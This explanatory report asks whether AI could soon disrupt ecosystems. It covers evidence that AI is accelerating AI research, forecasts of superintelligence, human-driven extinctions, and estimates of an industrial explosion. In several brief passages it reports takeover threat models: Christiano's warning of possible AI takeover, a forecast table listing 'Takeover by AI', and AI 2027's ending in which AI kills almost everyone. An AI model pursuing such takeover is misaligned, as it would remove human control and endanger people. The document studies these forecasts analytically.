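If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the productivity gain in three steps.

Progress comes from more compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic improvement has sped up. Suppose compute normally supplies a third of progress and algorithms supply two-thirds. Algorithms then have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate of progress (1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2). If the shares are equal, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

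Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, quadrupling the labour only doubles the pace of progress, because the pace grows with the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour supply has to keep growing more quickly just to hold the new pace. Anthropic has been at that pace for months. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now gives researchers the equivalent of about ten times as much working time. Hiring couldn't achieve the same effect, because ten people working together don't think ten times as fast as one.

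Anthropic's staff give a similar figure. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. But METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Cotra's result also depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour mattered only half as much as compute, a threefold improvement would take 27 times the labour, far more than the gain staff report.

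Self-reports at Anthropic have drawn criticism before. In April, after the company published a fourfold productivity figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, the figure meant Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely. In May 2026 METR criticised the sample size and framing of an Anthropic staff survey, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

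Controlled experiments should give better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. In February 2026 METR reported that many developers had declined to join its trial because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. The developers AI helps most were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025 but could say little about how much more.

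Even a tenfold gain in labour would not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Two years of progress at the old rate is about 28 points on Epoch's index, so a tenfold gain over that span is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining loop would need 15%.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws a similar distinction, finding the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The assessment counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not test Davidson's preferred version of the worry, in which a shortage of compute caps progress at several times today's pace. Nor does it show what would happen if compute stopped growing, since Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout.

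### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Tom's Hardware reports other figures from the same publication. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That result is remarkable, but AI is best at this kind of task because a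 computer can time the code. The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would raise researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. The reasoning is that people wouldn't spend time producing so much extra code if it were nearly worthless. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. They argue that much of the new code may go into products for customers, which earns money without improving the next model, and that people may produce more code simply because everyone can see how much they produce.

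According to Rodriguez, the share of research that Claude does from start to finish, with people still supervising, rose from almost nothing early in the year to about a quarter by August. If that quarter took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from help with the other three-quarters, which fits METR's finding that Claude works mainly as an assistant.

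OpenAI's evidence is harder to interpret. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI released the documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and classes the model as "High" for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "High" meant that a model was as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant. The company says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. But its internal data on task length fell short of prominent forecasts.

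Zvi reports that OpenAI has also published how the "perplexity" of its models has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure for pacing AI development. Outsiders could use it to see how quickly the basic models were improving, but not how much of the improvement came from AI.

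Google DeepMind's account has changed the most. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

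The same month as that report, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. On 28 October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more acceleration over the next year. In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

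The two positions may be closer than they sound. AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. An executive talking to investors also has reasons to describe the same facts more favorably than someone writing an internal assessment would. Google's steady index is evidence against an industry-wide acceleration, and it fits METR's lower figure for all developers.

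### Reasons to doubt that an explosion is close

Toby Ord gives the best-known alternative reading of the benchmark scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a jump in size usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that the rest of the data shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Others who credit spending on compute can point out that Google gave the same explanation for Argon.

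METR's statement about training compute partly answers this. If training compute grew no faster than before, it can't explain a lasting acceleration, though a company can concentrate its compute in one unusually large run. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it on public data, but the test convinced him. The unreleased models also kept improving quickly after Mythos, which would be unexpected if the acceleration came from a single large run.

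The evidence does not yet fully rule out spending as the cause. Davidson notes that hiring or compute for experiments might also have grown faster, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether they did.

Other critics accept that AI helps but dispute how much. The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger for progress to run away. Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller gap, with estimates of 4% to 9% a point that fall short of their threshold by a factor of about two to four. The two calculations may not measure the strength of the feedback in the same way, but it was too weak in both. Feedback that needs to be twice as strong could get there within a few generations of models, whereas feedback that needs to be ten times as strong might never do so.

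The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise that each further unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Cotra's estimate already includes these diminishing returns. Progress could still accelerate, because AI can also lower the price of research labour. But a company has to keep finding more labour, compute or money just to maintain the same rate of progress, and the money may run out first.

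Part of the dispute is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses a post by the policy analyst Dean Ball about what to call these processes. The Indian Express uses the term for an AI that designs its successor with no human involvement, which Anthropic plainly doesn't have. Brin used it for people and models working together, which every leading company has. Someone who hears that self-improvement has begun could take it to mean either.

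The gap between checkable and open-ended work also limits how far anyone can extrapolate. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks and says the connection to wider abilities is uncertain. If Anthropic's AI remained poor at deciding which research is worth doing, the acceleration would slow once most of the work left consisted of those decisions.

### What the forecasts are about

Cotra describes a naive extrapolation in which the speed-up keeps compounding and superintelligence arrives within a year. Rodriguez gives a simpler version, in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Six weeks is about half the length of today's largest training runs, so developers would need a new way of training models before progress could become that fast.

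Few forecasters simply extend the curve like this. They also forecast different events, and one in AI research can come years before anything that changes a landscape.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good at research as a whole that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when the second milestone will be reached, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

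Jack Clark forecast recursive self-improvement in a 4 May post quoted by Futunn. Shlegeris forecasts superintelligence itself. Paul Christiano, who argued in debates with Yudkowsky that AI progress would be gradual, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and warned of a possible takeover by AI systems.

Until this year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel announced a change of mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil is among those who still expect a longer wait, and gave two separate forecasts in a debate Patel published on 27 November.

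| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Shlegeris | November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano | November | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
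| Patel | November | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's forecasts show why it matters which event is being forecast. Someone can take seriously a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, well inside the near term as defined here, and still think full automation is as likely as not to come after 2040, which is outside it. Likewise, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would leave about nine years for any effect on ecosystems to appear before the end of 2036, but its arrival wouldn't establish that there would be an effect.

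The November forecasts are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues and Shlegeris all moved towards earlier dates after reading METR's assessment, though they couldn't see most of its evidence. If METR has misjudged the cause of the acceleration, they are all likely to be wrong. A broad survey of AI researchers taken since the assessment would help, but there doesn't seem to be one. The AAAI surveys are too old to reflect any of this.

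### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the forecast people most often compare with actual events. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and has killed almost everyone by 2030. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. The scenario doesn't reach that speedup until early 2027, so by their calculation events are five months ahead of it.

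Being ahead on one measure doesn't make the rest of the scenario more reliable by the same amount. The early chapters mostly extend trends in AI research. The later ones depend on what goals AI systems have, how governments respond and how quickly machines can act in the physical world. The Anthropic data have no bearing on any of these.

The forecasters behind the scenario have changed their dates several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The forecasters had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon and added three models, and Kokotajlo had also decided that an AI would need a shorter horizon than he had thought. By August their dates were only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,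 2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of them thought 2027 likely. Because these estimates have moved by a year or more on a few months of data, they could easily move back.

Most recent surprises have been towards faster progress, though. METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) that AI agents might match people on research projects lasting months in under a decade, if trends held. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt now says that forecast was seriously wrong, and that METR's result makes superintelligence within one to two years look much more likely to him. Even Ord's lower figure of 1.4 is above Greenblatt's range.

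In the Epoch and Kirgis experiments, however, models still failed at open-ended research that same autumn. The evidence supports a real chance of superintelligence before 2030 and a considerably larger chance before 2036, but neither date is reliable enough to plan around.

### What a pause would change

Almost all of these dates assume that companies keep developing AI at full speed. In June Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals did the same in a way that others could verify. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

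Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. Zvi's *AI #197* describes them as part of Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier. In a 30 November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

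Anthropic has also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The delay protects the public from some misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow AI's contribution to its own development, because the models that speed up Anthropic's research most are unreleased.

A government could require much longer delays from every company in its territory. To prevent superintelligence in the near term, a pause would probably have to last years and cover several countries. It would also have to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Otherwise researchers would keep finding better methods while chipmakers kept building chips, and the first company to resume training could make up much of the lost time at once.

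## Does human history show that a more intelligent species disrupts ecosystems quickly?

Even if superintelligence arrived before 2030, it could exist for years without changing a forest or a river. People who expect rapid changes often argue from the history of our own species. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that introductions to AI risk often begin with humanity's triumph over other animals, which they credit to intelligence. Applied to ecosystems, the argument goes like this:

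1. People dominate other species because people are more intelligent.
2. Human dominance transformed ecosystems all over the world.
3. An AI more intelligent than people would dominate in its turn, and would transform ecosystems again.
4. It would do so faster than people did, because it would think and improve faster.

Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, which are much stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People have hunted them, cleared their forests and protected them in national parks, and the gorillas had no say in any of it. The comparison illustrates well how one species can lose control of its future to another, but we can't infer from it whether the more powerful species will be cruel or kind, or how soon it will act.

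### The record of human dominance

At least 351 mammal species have died out in the last 126,000 years, and about 5,700 survive, according to Andermann, Faurby and colleagues in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020). They found that the extinction rate rose in four steps, which they date to 64,000–32,000, 16,000–9,500, 2,300–600 and 180–120 years ago. The first two steps overlap with the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas.

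Large animals suffered most. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Scavenging birds and dung beetles that depended on large animals died out too. The large species that survived became much rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates from genetic data that the total weight of large animals has fallen by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

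The speed of these losses varied widely. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, though the two coexisted for less time in some regions. New Zealand's large flightless birds had never encountered human hunters before people settled there in the 13th century. Hunting and forest fires then caused massive extinctions in less than two centuries, according to *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*.

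| Change | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Loss of Australia's large animals | About 13,500 years after people arrived |
| Loss of most large animals in the Americas | Roughly 8,000 to 15,000 years from start to finish |
| Loss of Madagascar's large animals | Roughly 3,000 to 9,000 years after people arrived |
| Loss of New Zealand's large birds | Less than 200 years after people arrived |
| Fourfold rise in the total weight of the world's land mammals, mostly people and livestock | About 175 years, since 1850 |
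| Use of more energy than in the previous 11,700 years | About 70 years, since 1950 |

Some researchers doubt that people caused all of the early losses. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* treats the causes as unresolved and considers, as one possibility, that people hunted populations already weakened by a changing climate. Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier ice-age cycles were just as severe but killed no comparable share of large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe and North America for at least 16 million years before they vanished. The geography of the losses also suggests a human cause. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* finds uniformly high losses where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and minimal losses in sub-Saharan Africa,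 where animals had evolved alongside our ancestors. Climate may have affected when some species died out, but it explains the worldwide pattern poorly.

Later changes are easier to see in the weight of animals than in the number of species. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the total for land mammals at about 120 million tonnes (nearly all of it wild) 100,000 years ago, 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago and 250 million tonnes in 1850. Mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes altogether. Livestock and pets make up 59% of that, people 36% and wild mammals 5%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The oldest figures are rough, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, many people who quote them ignore the uncertainty.

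Much of the shift is recent. In the 1850s, wild land and marine mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The Weizmann Institute, where the research team was based, puts the current weight of wild mammals at 60 million tonnes.

### Are extinctions still accelerating?

Andermann and colleagues calculate that mammals are now dying out about 1,700 times as fast as they were 126,000 years ago. That number is so large partly because the starting rate was so low, at about 0.04 extinctions a year for every million species, compared with about 62 now. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* uses a natural rate of 2 for birds, and the current mammal rate is about 31 times that. Bird extinctions peaked at about 80 times the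 natural rate around 1300, when people were settling New Zealand, Hawaii and other Pacific islands.

It is less clear that extinctions have sped up since 1950. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had disappeared since 1500. Three-quarters of these genera lived only on islands, and losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. When they added genera that are probably extinct but not confirmed, some decades since the 1960s also had high losses, but the peak did not change. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports similar results from the same researchers for 912 extinct species.

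Human power grew enormously in the 20th century without a matching rise in recorded extinctions. Wiens credits conservation with part of the slowdown in extinctions. Many of the most vulnerable island species had also already died out, and mainland species can survive for decades in shrinking habitats before they disappear.

Extinction is also a late sign of damage. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out. An ocean with less than a third of its whales and seals by weight is a very different ecosystem. If AI disrupted ecosystems within ten years, the damage would probably show up in populations and habitats long before extinction records.

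### Was it intelligence?

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, but its population grew from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries. By Andermann and colleagues' dates, our species had existed for more than 230,000 years before the extinction rate of mammals first rose. The total weight of the world's land mammals has quadrupled since 1850, and human brains can't have improved enough in that time to explain the increase.

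After people arrived, the extinctions took some 70 times as long in Australia as in New Zealand, even though the settlers of both belonged to the same species and were presumably about equally intelligent. The difference must come from things like the size of the land, the tools people brought and how easy the animals were to kill.

Grace argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has better technology because generations of people made discoveries and passed them on. Without those discoveries, Alice would have had no plumbing even if she had been twice as clever. Bob also has banks, the internet and millions of people to trade with.

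The number of people matters too. Andermann and colleagues tested how well single factors could reproduce the history of mammal extinctions. Human population density reproduced it with 96% accuracy, the area people occupied with 97%, and global temperature with 64%. A model that assumed a constant extinction rate still reached 59%, so all these scores look a little better than they are. They are also correlations, and population grew alongside farming, weapons and trade. Still, researchers can reproduce the extinction pattern very well without assuming that anyone became more intelligent.

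Energy explains much of what happened later. Our World in Data credits the growth in mammal biomass to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and land clearance, which let people and livestock outgrow what wild ecosystems could have fed. People have used roughly 22 zettajoules of energy since about 1950 (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules), and about 15 in the preceding 11,700 years. But New Zealand lost its giant birds without any coal or oil, so rapid damage doesn't require fossil energy where the wildlife is vulnerable enough.

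Intelligence also isn't always necessary to disrupt an ecosystem. The Pacific settlers brought rats, pigs and dogs, and Stolte reports that introduced predators and competitors seem to have wiped out many island species. Rats can empty nests without any planning. Grace makes the related point that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them.

Intelligence is still relevant. No other animal has built up a comparable culture or learned to burn coal, and humans probably needed intelligence to do both. But that intelligence affected ecosystems through knowledge, population size, tools and energy, and most of the delay came from having to accumulate them.

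### Was it the pursuit of growth?

Some ecological economists mostly blame an economic system for the damage to ecosystems. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo, of the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, accepts that people came to dominate the planet largely because of their intelligence. But he thinks the chief cause of the damage is the pursuit of economic growth as an end in itself, which he dates to the mid-20th century. He calls AI risk the "apex of growth mania" because he thinks companies are risking everyone's future for enormous returns.

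An explanation based on government growth targets fits the surge in energy use after 1950. It can't explain the extinction of mammoths or New Zealand's giant birds, which died out long before governments had such targets. Small groups of people hunting only for food could wipe out a population that reproduced slowly.

Rollo's argument is stronger as a reason to separate ability from aims. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s, Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown by more than 16,000%, and its wolf population by more than 1,800%. Europeans became more tolerant of large animals in that time, without becoming less intelligent or giving up industry. If aims can make that much difference among people, a superintelligence's effect would depend heavily on what it wanted, or on what its owners told it to do.

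### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Human dominance is also used as evidence that AI could suddenly leap ahead. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and are built in much the same way, yet only people have mathematics and spacecraft. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate in which Yudkowsky argued that for hundreds of millions of years better brains had given animals only slightly better memories or a few more instincts, and that language, abstract thought and advanced tools then all arrived in one transition. If a modest change to a brain could do that, a modest change to an AI might put it as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees.

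In a passage quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano answers that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, since their survival depended largely on other things. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better engineers could therefore go unused for millions of years and have huge effects when they came. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their models useful, so they should find most of the easy improvements early, and each one should add a little to what came before.

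A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes must have existed, since humans evolved. It argues that the important question is whether AI developers would miss similar ones. Developers do miss some. Training models to reason at length was a fairly simple idea, but the first models trained this way came out only in 2024. The immediate gain, however, was equal to about nine months of ordinary progress, far less than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

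Grace adds that some of the differences between humans and other apes may have helped mainly with communication. If so, much of the human leap came from learning from one another, and AI models already learn from what people have written. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects a version of the argument in which AI training should produce a fast learner inside a model, just as evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution does.

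Christiano's argument is stronger, because AI developers select for usefulness and evolution did not. That difference makes a leap less likely but doesn't rule one out. Even if humans did make a leap, most of the world's large mammals survived for a very long time afterward.

### What an AI would not have to repeat

An AI would not need 300,000 years to catch up with human culture, because it would start with most of what people have written down and with mines, farms, ports and power stations already running. If one copy of a model learned a skill through further training, its developers could copy the changes to all the others, whereas each new human surgeon has to train for years. Grace doubts much of the case for AI catastrophe, but guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

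Finding enough workers would also be less of a problem for AI. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that having the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on it did not make it quick. A single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann couldn't have made it quick either. But a company might run millions of copies of an AI, as Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI suggests, and together they would be more like a society than like one clever person.

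This weakens the objection that culture, not intelligence, made people powerful, because an AI could have both. But some knowledge exists only in habits and workshops, and Bob's power also depends on his wages, legal rights and other people's willingness to deal with him. People might refuse to give an AI property or authority, or its owners might keep everything it earned. The analogy is therefore decent evidence that a superintelligence with knowledge, numbers, energy and access to industry could become powerful enough to reshape ecosystems, but poor evidence that intelligence alone would be enough.

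Human history gives even less guidance about speed. New Zealand's extinctions, the fastest in the table, took up to two centuries on a pair of large islands with unusually defenceless birds. A threat within ten years would have to unfold many times faster and, to match the human record, across whole continents. But human history doesn't show the shortest time an AI would need, because human populations grow slowly. Even the fastest-growing ones take about 20 years to double, while a company can double the number of copies of an AI as soon as it has the chips to run them. Bulldozers and power stations can't be copied like that. How quickly an AI could build more of them depends on engineering, and we can learn little about that from how humans affected other species.

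## How fast could superior intelligence change the physical world?

Building another thousand excavators takes steel, engines and months of factory time, and a power station can take years. A superintelligence might design a better excavator on its first day, but the design would not affect a forest until somebody built, delivered and fueled the machine. Some delays would remain even with perfect planning, because concrete needs time to cure and a crop experiment takes a growing season.

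An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how one might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. Developers can train AI on plentiful records of office work, but data on physical work is expensive to gather. AI algorithms also double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots probably take one to four years. Even with a perfect design, manufacturers would need years to produce millions of robots.

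Once started, though, an industrial loop could be harder to stall than a software loop, because a robot factory can build another without new ideas, while software improves only when someone finds a better method. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

### People directed by AI

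The explosion Davidson and Hadshar describe begins without new robots. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch them and advise each one in real time, while other AI systems reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains. Workers become about twice as productive, an estimate based on the best workers in a firm producing 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation triples output, which is roughly the lead of top firms over average ones. The manual workforce then doubles as AI takes over office jobs and the people who held them move into factories and construction. The product is 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

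That looks too high, because leading firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers, and advice can't supply machines or locations. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes a much smaller gain in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). An American factory at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more out of its inputs than the average one, and Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of the spread between factories. Supplies also limit output. A sawmill, for example, needs about ten times as many logs to produce ten times as many planks.

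### Factories that build factories

Because people can work only so efficiently, further growth would depend on robots and other automated machines. A group of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they had built another group like themselves, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

To estimate how long that would take, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American manufacturing produces in a year with the value of its buildings and equipment. In 2022 it added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

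$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives both amounts in billions and inverts the general formula, dividing value added by capital. Neither error affects the result, because the units cancel and the worked examples divide in the right order. Official figures show that the amounts should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025), which uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, gives $2,684.5 billion for manufacturing in 2022, which would make the doubling time almost exactly two years. The Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values all private non-residential capital in the US at $33.7 trillion that year. Manufacturing could plausibly own $5.4 trillion (16%) of that, but hardly as little as $5.4 billion.

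Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing equipment. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The adjusted estimate is about a year or less.

The ratio also leaves out compounding and wear. If new equipment were put to use immediately and manufacturers reinvested everything it produced, capital would double in about 1.4 years instead of two, but replacing worn-out machines would offset some of that gain.

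As a check, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap planning by AI lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

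The agreement between the two estimates gives a false impression of precision. In one place the note puts the initial doubling time at around a year, and in another at "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of doubling about every two years. Over a decade, these differences become enormous:

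| Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 25 years (world output now) | 1.3-fold |
| 6 years (the world's robots recently) | 3.2-fold |
| 3 years | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 1,024-fold |

The starting date matters just as much. If industry began doubling every year at the end of 2026, it would be 1,024 times as large by the end of 2036, but only 32 times as large if the doubling began five years later.

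Doubling could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after little more than five years. This assumes that everything the robots need, including mines and power lines, becomes easier to build at the same pace.

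### Machines that double in weeks

Small things are usually quicker to build than large ones, and some bacteria can double in hours. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect an industrial explosion to end in nanotechnology, with very small machines that can assemble a wide range of objects. They also consider animals with brains, because bacteria may be too simple a comparison. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

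Rats show that physics allows something complicated to reproduce that quickly, but not that a human or AI engineer could design a machine that does the same and then builds a turbine. Rats also eat food that other organisms have already made. The comparison isn't strictly an upper bound either, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. This part of the note depends more than any other on knowledge that nobody has yet and on the physical experiments that Luuk expects to hold AI back, so it is the weakest basis for a forecast about the next ten years.

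### Growth calculated from what industries buy

Manufacturing can't keep doubling unless mining, power generation and construction grow too. Binder (2026) accounts for these industries in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by using input-output tables, which are official records of what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting shows how much ore, electricity and machining it uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

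In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder uses data on 398 American industries, including how much equipment each needs and how fast it wears out, to calculate the maximum rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The calculation assumes that machines do all the work but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. With factories running at the intensity of a national emergency, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. If every machine ran all week without a break, it would double in nine months. When people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it, these doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

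The cost of robots barely affects the result. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Most of the effort goes into machinery, metals, construction and energy.

Today's economy couldn't grow that fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the shift in production without letting people's consumption fall. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but energy output would take longer. With half of output reinvested and six-month construction delays, energy output would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

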